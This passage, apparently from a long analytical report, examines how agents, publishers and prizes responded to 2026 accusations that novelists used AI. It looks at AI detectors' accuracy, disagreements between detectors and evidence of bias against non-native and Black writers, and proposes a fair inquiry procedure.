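Accuracy figures, then, can't be applied directly to one book. A newsletter writer who signs as Emily discussed this problem in October in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), after an accusation against another prizewinning author. A publisher can respond by testing the author's earlier work. If a detector flagged a manuscript that Falade could show he wrote in 2017, its result for the new novel would be nearly worthless. His natural style would be a much less likely explanation if the detector flagged the new novel but none of several older manuscripts.

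### When detectors disagree

Detectors sometimes give different results for the same book. When Pangram flagged *Wild Horse Country*, Schmidt asked why it had done so if two other detectors had not. A majority vote would count a weak detector's result as much as a strong one's.

Suppose Pangram flags a novel and two other detectors pass it. For illustration, say Pangram catches 95 percent of AI texts, the other two each miss 30 percent, all three wrongly flag 1 percent of human texts, and their errors are independent. If 5 percent of manuscripts are AI-written, the chance that AI wrote this one is about 31 percent, down from 83 percent with Pangram's flag alone. If an editor already had good reasons, independent of the detectors, to put the chance at 50 percent, it would be about 90 percent after all three results. The two clean results would lower the chance much more if those detectors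 rarely missed AI text.

If Originality.ai flags a novel and other detectors don't, there is good reason to doubt the flag, because Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10 percent of the human-written fiction in Epoch AI's test.

Some disagreements come from how people run the tests. One person may have submitted the whole book and another a sample chapter, or they may have used versions released months apart. One detector may label a text "mixed" where another offers only "human" or "AI". An editor should submit the same chapters to each detector, record the version and cutoff, and compare the labels for each window of text. If every detector flags chapter 12 but they disagree about the rest, she can start by asking for the drafts of that chapter.

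### Detector use on Falade's manuscript

Gerald's agency reportedly ran no detector on *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. According to SmarterArticles, some trade publications said they had tested the book with Pangram. Falade blames a journalist for a test he says he never agreed to, but it is unclear whether one of these publications also ran that test.

No score for the book appears to be public. A score would mean little without the software version and the label given to each section of text. Pangram released a major new model on 29 July, the day the agents withdrew the book, so a test run that week could have used the old model or the new one.

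A scan would have cost the agents little. Desai and colleagues give Pangram's standard price as five cents per 100 words, so an 80,000-word novel costs $40 to test. Gerald considers such software unreliable, and a flag would not have proved who wrote the book. But he could have used it to choose which chapters to ask Falade about in their first conversation, weeks before the auction money and the rumours raised the stakes. A clean result would not have ruled out AI, but it would have given the agency something to show the editor who had raised doubts.

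### Consent and confidentiality

Testing an unpublished novel requires sending a copy to another company. The author may reasonably worry that the text will leak or that an AI company will train a model on it. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* reports that text submitted to Pangram is not used to train further AI models. Pangram has also passed a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, in which an outside firm checks a company's data-security controls over several months. Other detectors and general-purpose chatbots have their own terms, which a user who pastes in a manuscript may not have read.

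Even if the service is secure, the person who uploads the book can pass on the report, quote one number from it, or publish it before the author has seen it. An agent or publisher can agree rules with the author in advance, but a journalist who obtains a leaked manuscript usually has no such agreement. In the United States, copying a whole unpublished novel without permission may also infringe copyright. The journalist could argue that the test was fair use, which allows some unauthorised copying for purposes such as reporting, but courts consider how much someone copied and whether the work was unpublished.

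Agents and publishers can deal with most of this in a short written agreement before submission. It should specify the detector, who will see the report and how long the detection company will keep the text, and guarantee the author the full result and time to respond. An author may refuse testing because she distrusts technology companies, so refusal is weak evidence of AI use. She could offer to test the book herself, but the agent would have to trust that she had tested the same text. They would do better to run the test together on the file the agent plans to send out.

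## How agents, publishers and prizes decided other disputed cases

At least four other writers faced accusations like those against Falade in 2026. Mia Ballard and Thélyson Orélien lost their publishers, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent, and Jamir Nazir became the subject of a dispute over a short story prize. In each case, the publisher, agent or prize organizers had to decide how to respond before anyone had established how the author wrote the work.

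### *Shy Girl*

Ballard published *Shy Girl* herself in February 2025. In the novel, a broke young woman agrees to live as a rich man's pet if he pays her debts. Hachette bought the book after it became a minor hit, released a British edition that November and scheduled an American one for the spring of 2026.

Readers raised the first doubts. A Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor complained that almost every noun had an adjective, that similes accompanied the action and that descriptions came in threes. *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (Wall, 2026) dates the Reddit discussion to mid-2025, which would put it before Hachette's British edition, but Frank Landymore's Futurism article dates the post to January 2026. A nearly three-hour YouTube video made the same case and drew more than 1.2 million views. According to Publishers Weekly (2026), the publishing consultant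 Thad McIlroy wrote that it "strains credulity" to think nobody at Hachette knew about the online discussions, because online talk is the main reason publishers buy self-published books.

Hachette withdrew Ballard's *Shy Girl* in March, a day after the New York Times showed it evidence of AI use, according to The Washington Times (2026). *Tried by Algorithm*, by the newsletter writer whitneyafoster, treats that speed as proof that the process was broken, whatever Ballard had done. But Hachette told the Wall Street Journal that its British and American imprints had been investigating for weeks. It also said that Orbit, the American imprint, "decided to cancel the book…prior to article", according to *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026).

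These accounts are compatible. Hachette could have investigated for weeks, heard from the Times, and then decided before the newspaper printed its story, so a decision made "prior to article" may still have come after the newspaper's call. If Hachette had already finished investigating, the call only hastened the announcement. If it hadn't, the reporter's deadline may have cut the inquiry short. Hachette has not published what it tested or found, and Wall notes that it made no definitive statement on the claims.

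Ballard denied using AI herself and blamed someone who had edited the self-published version. She said she could not give details because she was pursuing legal action, and that her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do". If her account is true, she deceived nobody, but Hachette still had a book with machine-written sentences in it. Hachette could have cancelled the book for that reason and said publicly that it accepted her explanation. Instead, it spoke only of protecting "original creative expression and storytelling". Wall argues that the cancellation seems to confirm guilt when it may only reflect doubt. McIlroy complained that Ballard had no chance to defend herself in public. It is not known whether Hachette questioned her privately.

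Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that limits on AI tend to reflect a publisher's market position more than its ethics, and that Hachette became concerned only after readers pushed back. The timing fits her explanation, but the readers also pointed to passages in the book, so Hachette may have been responding to that evidence as well as to the pushback.

Hachette stopped selling the British edition, which had sold 1,800 print copies, and cancelled the American one. In April, James Taranto of the Wall Street Journal wrote that a blogger, Audrey Hinson, had traced Pangram's report on the novel to a copy on a piracy website. The pirated text may have matched Hachette's edition exactly, but a publisher relying on the widely quoted 78 percent score would have needed to check that or scan its own file instead.

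### "The Serpent in the Grove"

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is for unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words. Some of the public suspicion about Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" concerned its dashes and syntax. The story's publisher asked a chatbot whether the story was written with AI.

A chatbot asked whether a story is AI-written will usually answer even when it can't tell, and it can give fluent reasons for either answer. By late 2026 the best general-purpose models were good at detecting AI writing, but older ones did little better than guessing. A verdict is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which model gave it, exactly what the model was asked, and how accurate it has been on stories whose origin is known.

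The prize has named five regional winners a year since 2012, so 55 winning stories predate ChatGPT. The publisher could have tested the chatbot in an afternoon by asking it the same question about each of them. If it had called five of them machine-written, its answer about Nazir's story would have been worth very little. Even if it had cleared all 55, its error rate could still have been about 5 percent, and it might have recognised some of the stories from its training data.

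### *C'était ça ou mourir*

The Haitian-Canadian poet and novelist Orélien was accused of using AI after his novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die") was longlisted for the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize. At first, the public case against him rested on an AI detector's score. When his Montreal publisher, Boréal, asked him, he repeatedly assured the firm that he had not used AI to create the novel.

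The Goncourt jury announces its winner in early November, so it could not wait for a long inquiry. According to Entangled Text, the novel dropped out of contention in October over the AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism. The publisher, Boréal, had no such deadline and took about a month.

On 21 October Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien. It said that new evidence, confirmed in the past few days, indicated that AI had played a part "in the writing process", according to La Télé's wire report, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026). It would not reprint the novel or publish his other books. Fabris (2026) reported in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* that the evidence was traces in the metadata of the novel's files.

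Several headlines went further than that evidence. For example, Euronews' *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026) announced that AI had been used "to write" the book. But writing can include research, and Orélien acknowledged that same day that he had used AI for research, according to Bossa's *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (2026). The next day, RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reported that he still maintained he had written the book. Legouge's *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* (2026) pointed out that the traces did not yet show precisely what the AI had done.

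Boréal's decision is easier to defend as a response to a broken assurance than as a judgment about whether AI wrote the prose. If an author says several times that he never used AI and his files suggest otherwise, a publisher can reasonably stop trusting him without knowing how many sentences a model wrote. This still depends on what Boréal asked, because he may not have thought that research counted as using AI.

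The plagiarism claims are separate from the AI claims. A La Télé headline reports that Orélien denied using AI for the novel but admitted plagiarism. Anyone can check a plagiarism claim by comparing the disputed passage with the original, without a detector or drafts. Copying may also breach an author's promise that the work is original, even if no AI was involved. The admission makes Orélien less credible, but copying from another writer is little evidence that a model wrote the rest of the novel. Both complaints contributed to the book's exit from the Goncourt, so the exit can't be read as a ruling on AI.

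The German publisher Rowohlt dropped the novel too.

### *Wild Horse Country*

O'Connor Mertens's first novel is a love story about an Englishwoman who inherits a mustang sanctuary in Nevada. In November 2026 her agent, Sara O'Keefe, was offering it in several countries. O'Keefe had already run parts of the text through two AI detectors, Grammarly's and Winston AI's, and both had classified them as human-written.

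A British publisher then ran the manuscript through Pangram, which indicated AI-generated text. The publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House UK (Friedman, 2026, *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*). O'Keefe wrote in a letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reposted, that she had learned of the concern at nine that morning. By the time she wrote it, apparently later the same day, she had consulted her agency's two managing directors and dropped her client "out of an abundance of caution".

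The letter includes no score, does not identify the flagged chapters, and does not show whether Pangram labelled all of the text as AI-generated or only parts of it. O'Keefe had tested only portions, so the detectors may not have been run on the same pages. O'Keefe wrote that Pangram's result contradicted the author's denial, but it is unclear whether anyone checked which Grammarly features she had switched on.

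Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, argues that records such as O'Connor Mertens's eleven drafts and notebook prove little, because a writer can give all her notes and drafts to a model and ask it to mend a plot hole or fix the pacing. Good records even help the model do this well. But a full set of drafts can show where a particular passage came from. Suppose Pangram flagged a scene. If it began as two clumsy paragraphs in draft three and grew over the next five drafts, that history supports the author's claim to have written it. If it first appeared, complete and polished, in draft nine, the agent has reason to ask how it was written. Software can compare the drafts in minutes, and a person can read the history of ten flagged scenes in a day or two. O'Keefe mentions no such comparison in the letter.

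The agency suspended every deal and promised to undo those already agreed. The deals reportedly included a two-book pre-empt (an offer high enough to take a book off the market before an auction) from the German publisher Ullstein and offers from the Netherlands and Italy, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). A source told The InSneider that the American rights were about to sell for "a ton" of money. In a statement, O'Connor Mertens denied using AI and cited her drafts, handwritten notes and research, The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reported. Some agents were angry that O'Keefe had not defended her.

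The table compares the three book cases with Falade's.

| | Ballard | Orélien | O'Connor Mertens | Falade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the doubt | Readers, then the New York Times | Accusations after the Goncourt longlist | A publisher's scan | An editor's reading |
| Evidence | Hachette's unpublished review; a Pangram score from outside | A detector score, then file metadata | Two clean scans of portions, one Pangram flag, eleven drafts | Author's answers; no scan by the agency |
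| Who decided | Hachette | Boréal | Her agent and two managing directors | His agents |
| Time taken | A day after the Times's approach; weeks by Hachette's account | About a month | Apparently one day | Weeks after the first doubt, hours after the last meeting |
| Author's answer | Denied it; blamed an editor | Denied AI wrote it; admitted research use | Denied it; admitted grammar tools | Denied it; admitted research use |
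| Result | British edition withdrawn, American cancelled | No reprint or further books | Agent left; deals suspended or undone | Book withdrawn; deals ended |

### Pausing, asking and announcing

O'Keefe suspended the deals and announced their end in the same sentence of the letter. A suspension alone would have protected the buyers for a while, because they don't have to pay or announce anything while a deal is on hold.

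Pausing the deals instead of withdrawing the book at once could save an innocent author a lot of money. Suppose, using invented figures, that the deals are worth $400,000 and the agent puts the chance that the author is innocent at 30 percent. The expected loss from wrongly withdrawing the book is 0.3 × $400,000, or $120,000. Now suppose the agent pauses for two weeks and a quarter of the money is lost because buyers lose interest. If the inquiry is sure to clear an innocent author, the expected loss falls to $30,000. If it would clear her only half the time, the expected loss is $75,000. A pause is therefore worthwhile even when the agent thinks the author probably used AI, unless it harms the buyers or the agency by more than it saves.

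Agents can also choose how many people to tell. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?* (2026), the American agent Kate McKean explained that if she suspected a client, she would reread the book several times rather than use software, and then talk to the client "immediately and exclusively". This works best if the agent is the first to have doubts. O'Keefe could not keep the matter entirely private, since a publisher had brought it to her, but she could have asked that publisher to keep it confidential for a few days.

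A statement about suspected AI use can hurt the author by saying too little or too much. Hachette said so little about Ballard's case that readers could assume the worst. O'Keefe told buyers that software results contradicted the account of her client, O'Connor Mertens, and her letter soon reached a newsletter. But the letter also set out the author's denial, the drafts and the two clean scans, so outsiders know more about O'Connor Mertens's defence than about Ballard's. At that stage, buyers needed only a short note saying that the agency had paused the sale to check a question about the manuscript.

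Which detectors an agent runs, and when, matters more than how many. O'Keefe ran two and still learned of the problem from a buyer, who had used a third. Friedman says agents and publishers largely use Pangram. To avoid being in O'Keefe's position, an agent should scan the whole manuscript with the software buyers are likely to use, and discuss any flag with the author, before submitting it.

*Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End* (Friedman, 2026) predicted in October that such scandals would soon fade, because those of 2026 involved books that publishers had bought before detection tools spread. The *Wild Horse Country* case broke less than a month later. The case partly supports her prediction, since the British publisher scanned the book before buying it. But publishers elsewhere had already made offers, so one company's precaution led to an international scandal. Her prediction looks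 more plausible if agents scan books before submitting them. If each publisher scans separately during an auction, the scandals may just happen earlier in the publishing process.

None of the companies that dropped these authors appears to have issued a correction. Perhaps none was due, but an agent who has cut ties has little reason to keep investigating, and a publisher that reopens a case risks finding that it wronged someone. If new evidence cleared O'Connor Mertens, it is uncertain who would tell the publishers that received O'Keefe's letter.

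### Why an agent might withdraw at once

An agent selling a book in six countries may have six publishers making plans based on what she tells them. Any day, one of them might sign a contract, pay a translator or announce the book. If she knows of a serious doubt and says nothing, she lets them take a risk she would want to know about in their place. Her agency may also face a claim that it misled them.

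Falade's case supports this argument. When his agents lost confidence in him, weeks after the first doubt arose, they had to undo American and British sales and a television auction. Stopping earlier would have disappointed fewer people and might have kept the case out of the newspapers.

An agent may also doubt that more time would bring an answer. Boréal had about a month, the author's files and an outside analysis, and still could not establish exactly how he had used AI. An agent who expects to be just as uncertain in two weeks can argue that waiting would only postpone the same decision while rumours spread.

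These are strong reasons to tell buyers quickly, but weaker reasons to drop the author the same day. A buyer who knows about the doubt and has agreed to wait is not being misled, and the agent can still drop the author two weeks later. The worry that an inquiry might prove nothing is more serious, but even a short one can catch simple mistakes, such as scanning the wrong file or flagging text that the author can trace through her drafts.

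### Why the trade might want a fixed procedure

Publishers or film companies pay literary scouts such as Kelly Farber to tell them about promising books before rivals hear of them. In the Bookseller comment piece *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, Farber called for collective action as AI grows more sophisticated and "industry witch hunts explode".

Agents acting alone have reasons to be harsher than they might all prefer. McKean says that if she read an excellent manuscript from a stranger and suspected AI, she would probably pass, because if a person did write it, another agent will take it. That is sensible for one busy agent, but if every agent reasons the same way, nobody takes the book, and a vague suspicion has the effect of a ban. Similarly, if other agencies drop accused authors within hours, an agent who pauses a sale for a two-week inquiry may look to buyers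 as if she is protecting a client. A shared rule would let her tell them that every agency follows the same procedure.

With a procedure, authors would also know before any accusation which records to keep and how long they would have to reply. O'Connor Mertens apparently had less than a day and Orélien had weeks, and the difference had nothing to do with the strength of the evidence.

The five cases suggest what a workable procedure would need:

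1. The agent tells current buyers that the sale is on hold, without accusing the author.
2. The author receives the full scan, including the flagged passages, the software version and the exact file tested.
3. The author has ten working days to answer in writing and supply drafts of those passages.
4. Someone who has no money in the deal compares the passages with the drafts.
5. The agent tells everyone who received the first notice how the inquiry ended, even if it ended without an answer.

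The hardest part would be deciding what to do when an inquiry ends without an answer, as Boréal's did. The trade could agree that an author keeps the deal unless the evidence makes AI writing more likely than not. Some publishers would refuse, because they would rather lose a good book than risk a scandal. A milder rule would let any buyer withdraw but require everyone to describe the result as unresolved. This would not save the deal, but it might help the author find another.

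Someone would have to organise agreement on any of this. The Association of American Literary Agents already has a special committee on AI. Its chair, Hannah Bowman, told Publishers Weekly that everyone involved in publishing a book needs "transparency and clarity" about the AI tools they use. But the association could not bind anyone in London or Montreal, and the disputed books were being sold across borders.

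The agents would also need legal advice. Competing firms can usually agree on good practice, such as how long an author has to reply. But an agreement not to represent anyone a certain program flags would look more like a boycott, which competition law may forbid. The safer course would be to standardise the inquiry and let each agency decide for itself.

### What a dropped author can do

A dropped author can look for another agent, but any new agent is likely to search her name. McKean asks writers on her submission form whether they used AI, and those who answer yes cannot submit to her. McKean does not count using a chatbot for research, but an author who did what Falade says he did might not know that when filling in the form. A dropped author would probably do best to raise the accusation herself and offer the scan and the drafts together. She should also find out whether her old agency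 would claim a commission if the book later sold to a publisher the agency had approached.

An author can also publish independently, as Ballard had already done with *Shy Girl*, which had collected more than 4,900 ratings on the reader website Goodreads. If her publisher has stopped selling the book, she must first get her rights back, which normally requires a clause in the contract or a written release. Independent publication would bring sales income but no advance, and few authors would earn as much from it as Falade and O'Connor Mertens would have earned from the deals they lost.

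Any claim O'Connor Mertens makes for breach of contract would depend on whom she sues. A publisher that cancels a signed contract without being able to show that the author broke it may owe her the rest of the advance. Lost royalties are harder to claim, since nobody knows how many copies an unpublished book would have sold. The agency agreement usually allows an agent to drop a client, so doing so is often not a breach in itself. But an agent acts for the author and is supposed to follow her instructions, so O'Connor Mertens might have a claim if O'Keefe cancelled agreed sales against her wishes. It is not known what she agreed to or whether any of the contracts had been signed.

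Ballard reportedly planned to sue the freelance editor. To win, she would have to prove that the editor put machine-written text into her novel, which would confirm the public suspicion about the prose. A win might clear her of dishonesty, but a freelancer probably couldn't afford to compensate her for a lost American edition.

Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, an author suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the accusation was false. In England, where O'Connor Mertens lives, she would have to show serious harm to her reputation. A defendant relying on truth would then have to prove that the accusation was true, which would be difficult with a single detector result.

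English law gives defendants other protections. Qualified privilege often protects a person who warns others with a legitimate interest, such as an agent writing to publishers who are considering a book. The defence covers even false statements, unless the writer acted with malice. The claim would also depend on the exact words. "We could not authenticate the manuscript" describes what the agency knows, which is hard to prove false, while "she lied about using AI" is a direct accusation. A claimant normally has one year from publication to sue.

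Taranto suggested that Ballard might also sue her accusers for copyright infringement over the pirated copy and for tortious interference (wrongfully causing someone to break off a contract or business relationship). The infringement claim would not settle who wrote the book. The interference claim would probably fail if the accusers only passed on accurate information.

None of these disputes appears to have led to a public court case. Ballard said in March that she was pursuing legal action, Falade hired a lawyer, and Entangled Text reported in November that O'Connor Mertens was taking legal advice. Friedman wrote on 27 November that no one seemed to be suing. She wondered why lawyers weren't taking cases for a share of the winnings, or why the Authors Guild wasn't taking one up, if they thought they could win.

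The lack of lawsuits is only weak evidence that the accusations are true. Litigation is slow and too expensive for most novelists, and Hachette had withdrawn *Shy Girl* only eight months earlier. Friedman also warns that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, would be "very bruising". An author could have to produce her drafts, emails and chatbot accounts, which might deter a guilty author or an innocent one who values her privacy. A court could also order a publisher or agent to produce the full scan, the messages about it and any record of the author's answers. None of the companies in these cases has published all of that.

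## Whether suspicion falls more heavily on Black and non-native English writers

Several of the writers accused of using AI in 2026 are Black, and Falade thinks this is no coincidence. He said in a statement to the Guardian, quoted by Katsha, that three Black authors had received major deals that year and all "later had deals cancelled or disrupted following suspicions about AI". He blamed an assumption that when a Black writer's work attracts attention, it "could not possibly be their own". He added that popular white writers have talked publicly about using AI and are "still doing fine".

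Arts Lounge NYC identifies the other two authors as Mia Ballard and H.M. Wolfe, who wrote the viral romance *Daggermouth*. The Atlantic reported finding "substantial AI text" in Wolfe's novel, and she denied using AI. Arts Lounge NYC says she lost her deal, but the creative writing professor Suyi Davies Okungbowa writes in Literary Hub's *Whose Language?* (2026) that the book was "allowed to go forward". Falade's wording, "cancelled or disrupted", could cover either outcome. His "this year" is imprecise for Ballard, because Hachette already had a British edition of *Shy Girl* on sale in November 2025.

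The comparison with white writers is the weakest part of his statement. When a writer admits to using AI, the publisher can decide whether to accept that, whereas Falade, Ballard and Wolfe all deny using it to write their books. A closer comparison would be a white author who denied using AI, faced similar evidence and kept the deal, but his statement doesn't include one.

The debate over bias often conflates three claims: that readers suspect Black authors sooner, that detectors make more mistakes with some kinds of English, and that institutions give some authors less chance to respond. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a detector might be equally accurate on everyone's prose, while the people using it mostly tested books by Black authors.

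### Whether readers suspect Black authors sooner

Researchers could test this directly by showing editors chapters from novels published before ChatGPT under different names and author photographs. Any difference in how often editors suspected the same chapter of being AI-written would come from what they believed about the author. Economists have long used this method with CVs to measure discrimination in hiring.

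Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, discuss an earlier paper suggesting that people more readily suspect Asian and Hispanic writers of using AI if they believe the writers are domestic students, but they point out that it offered no experimental results. Their own study tested software rather than readers.

Two findings from other research make such a bias plausible, though neither concerns race. In one test, people who rarely use chatbots wrongly flagged about half of the human-written news articles as AI-written, and a name or nationality could easily sway judgements that poor. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, cites research in which labelling a passage as AI-written affected people's ratings more than the passage itself did.

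Some writers argue from history instead. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize for African Writing, told NPR in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) that publishing has always had racism and that people are now using AI accusations in the same way. Arts Lounge NYC recalls that publishers rejected Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* and that a critic traced Amos Tutuola's *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* to non-African fairy tales. Tutuola's case is closer to an AI accusation because the critic questioned where his material came from, while Achebe's publishers disliked his book rather than doubting that he wrote it.

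In Falade's case, the little evidence about readers is mixed. Fourteen publishers bid for the novel, so most of the editors who read it evidently did not assume that he couldn't have written it. The InSneider heard that some publishers may have attributed the oddities in his prose to his being from abroad, in which case his nationality made them less suspicious. The editor who first raised doubts reportedly reacted to the cadence of the sentences. But an editor who already doubts an author may be more likely to notice a machine-like cadence, and nobody has identified this editor or asked her about it.

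### What a list of cases leaves out

Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* that Radical Books Collective, which runs book clubs and literary events, posted a list of Black authors caught up in AI or plagiarism scandals. The list named Nazir, Falade, Orélien and the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. NPR reported that all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite.

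Such lists can look like stronger evidence than they are because they leave out some accused authors. If one in ten authors with major deals were Black (an invented figure) and suspicion fell at random, the chance that three accused authors would all be Black would be one in 1,000. That calculation works only if the three were all the authors accused or a random sample of them, but Falade picked his three because they were Black. Okungbowa's longer list in Literary Hub leaves out Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent dropped her, apparently within a day.

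Interpreting even a complete list of accusations would require knowing how many authors in each group were checked. Suppose 20 Black authors and 180 others sign major deals, and three from each group lose them over suspected AI use. The Black authors' rate is 15 percent and the others' is 1.7 percent, a ninefold gap. If people had checked all 20 of the Black authors' books but only 20 of the others', a check would have been equally likely to end a deal in either group, and the whole gap would come from the choice of whom to check. If they had checked all 200 authors' books, the gap would have to come from the detectors, from how publishers responded, or from how many authors in each group had used AI.

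An agent who suspects a client of using AI may settle the matter with her privately, and the case never becomes public. If agents did this more often for white clients, the public cases could be mostly Black authors even if editors had doubted everyone equally. If agents instead rejected Black authors' submissions on a vague suspicion, the public cases would understate the problem, because those authors never had a deal to lose.

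### Detectors and learners' English

The evidence on detection software is much better. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on essays written for the TOEFL, an exam for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and 97.8 percent were flagged by at least one detector, according to Working Educators. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays.

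James Zou, one of the researchers, told Education Week (2023) that the detectors relied on perplexity, which is low when a text uses common, unsurprising words. A learner with a small vocabulary might write "The food was very good", while a fluent writer might write "I could have licked the plate".

The researchers tested this explanation by changing only the wording. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors then flagged far fewer of these essays as AI-written, even though a model had now reworded them. Simplifying the vocabulary in the American children's essays had the opposite effect.

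Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). A chapter of a novel is well above that length, so the gap would arise mainly when an editor pastes in a single paragraph.

### Newer tests on more kinds of English

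In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) tested 16 detectors on student essays for bias by race, gender, economic status and whether the student was still learning English. According to the researchers' summary for Pindrop, only 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and trait showed a bias that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and these biases pointed in different directions. The clearest pattern was that most detectors flagged English learners more often.

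Basu and colleagues tested four free detectors on a wider range of writing. All four recognised African American students' essays as human at least as often as white students' essays. But all four made more mistakes on short texts in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar that some Black Americans speak, than on short texts in standard American English.

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, found almost the reverse for dialect. When he set a detector to catch 90 percent of AI texts, it wrongly flagged 8 percent of formal essays by native speakers, but only about 0.1 percent of human-written texts in African American English, learners' English or Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

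| Human-written texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by African American students | Desklib (Basu and colleagues) | 13% |
| Essays by white students | Desklib | 14% |
| Essays by English learners | Desklib | 23% |
| Essays by other students | Desklib | 15% |
| Short texts in African American Vernacular English | Desklib | 80% |
| Short texts in standard American English | Desklib | 65% |
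| Formal essays by native speakers | ELECTRA (Smirnov) | 8% |
| African American English, Hinglish and learners' English | ELECTRA | About 0.1% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from where each study set the cutoff. Basu and colleagues used each detector's default. Smirnov's detector also flagged 46.5 percent of the Hinglish texts at its default cutoff, but almost none after he changed it. The same software can therefore look badly biased or nearly fair depending on a setting that someone reading the report may never see. The studies also used different texts, and Basu and colleagues tested dialect on tweets and messages, which are too short for detectors to judge reliably.

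Smirnov's results also complicate the explanation from 2023. He found that correcting the grammar of a non-native essay raised its AI score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas enriching the vocabulary with ChatGPT had made such essays look more human. Both results would make sense if simple words make learners' English easier to predict and mistakes make it harder. Correcting the grammar would then make an essay more predictable, because it removes the mistakes and leaves the simple words.

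A non-native English writer who hires a human editor can't know whether the edits will make a detector more or less likely to flag her work as AI-generated. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with their professionally edited versions. On papers from before ChatGPT, the 13 detectors they tested had false positive rates ranging from 0 to 100 percent. Editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7 to 7.6 percent and raised another's from 19.9 to 27.3 percent. They tested public detectors, not the commercial ones that publishers use.

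Hardly any of this research concerns African English. *Who Writes What* (2025), which studied how authors' traits affect AI detection, relied mainly on texts by Asian learners of English. Learners also don't represent Nigerian novelists well, since English is Nigeria's official language.

### African fiction and Pangram

The closest thing to a test of Pangram on African fiction came from another accusation. In October 2026, Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for his short story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, the journalist Vauhini Vara reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had flagged almost the whole story. According to Mutsaka, the only part it didn't flag was an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and suggested that detection software was biased against African writers.

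The Atlantic told NPR that Pangram had classed the stories of all 25 previous Caine Prize winners as entirely human. The prize is for African writers, several of the winners have been Nigerian, and their stories are much closer to Falade's novel than exam essays are. This is strong evidence that Pangram does not flag African fiction at anything like the 61 percent rate of the 2023 detectors, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias. If Pangram wrongly flagged 5 percent of such stories, it would clear all 25 about 28 percent of the time (0.95²⁵). If it wrongly flagged 10 percent, it would clear them all about 7 percent of the time.

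The prize's investigators then spent a month examining Kundizeza's story. They interviewed him, the judges and the magazine that first published it, and an independent forensic investigator analysed his drafts. NPR reported that the timestamps showed 27 hours of work. In November the prize confirmed him as the winner of its £10,000 award (Whitehead, 2026, *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Winner of AI Allegations After Forensic Review*).

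If the investigators were right, Pangram made a serious mistake on a story by an African writer. One mistake doesn't show that it errs more often on African writers' work than on other writers'. NPR reports that most studies of Pangram found no false positives on non-native English. A better test could compare its results on several hundred stories that African magazines published before ChatGPT's release with its results on American and British stories from the same years.

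### The argument from formal Nigerian English

Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* offers an explanation that does not depend on prejudice. Schools in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and other former British colonies taught formal English, with an emphasis on correctness and structure. A Nigerian in America may still write "whilst" for "while" and "kindly" for "please", and a Lagos lawyer may use a long, balanced sentence to show he is serious. An American editor who isn't used to this style may find it too polished and suspect that AI wrote it.

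Smirnov's findings support part of the argument. At its default cutoff, his detector flagged 70 percent of formal essays by native speakers and a third of professional journalism, which he attributes to the predictability of formal prose. Such a detector would penalise formal writers from any country, so Nigerians would be penalised more only if they wrote formally more often. That is plausible, but the article includes no measurements of how often they do.

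The argument fits Falade's novel less well. The reported complaints were about too many "this, not that" sentences, off-kilter metaphors and a flat style. Formal schooling might explain the balanced sentences, but it doesn't obviously produce strange metaphors. British words such as "whilst" should also help an author, at least with detection software, because models tend towards American usage, as GPT-4.1 did when it rewrote Agatha Christie. A crime novelist also chooses his narrator's voice, which may be nothing like the English he learned at school.

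If Falade's 2017 manuscripts matched the novel's style, that would help his case more than a difference would hurt it. Kundizeza faced the objection that his winning story differed from his earlier work, and replied that a writer can improve "substantially after five or more years".

### Whether some authors get less chance to answer

No publisher or agency has released the records needed to test whether institutions treat accused authors unequally. Those records would have to show when the first doubt arose, what evidence the institution had, how long the author had to reply, and what the institution decided. Researchers could then compare authors of different races who faced similar evidence.

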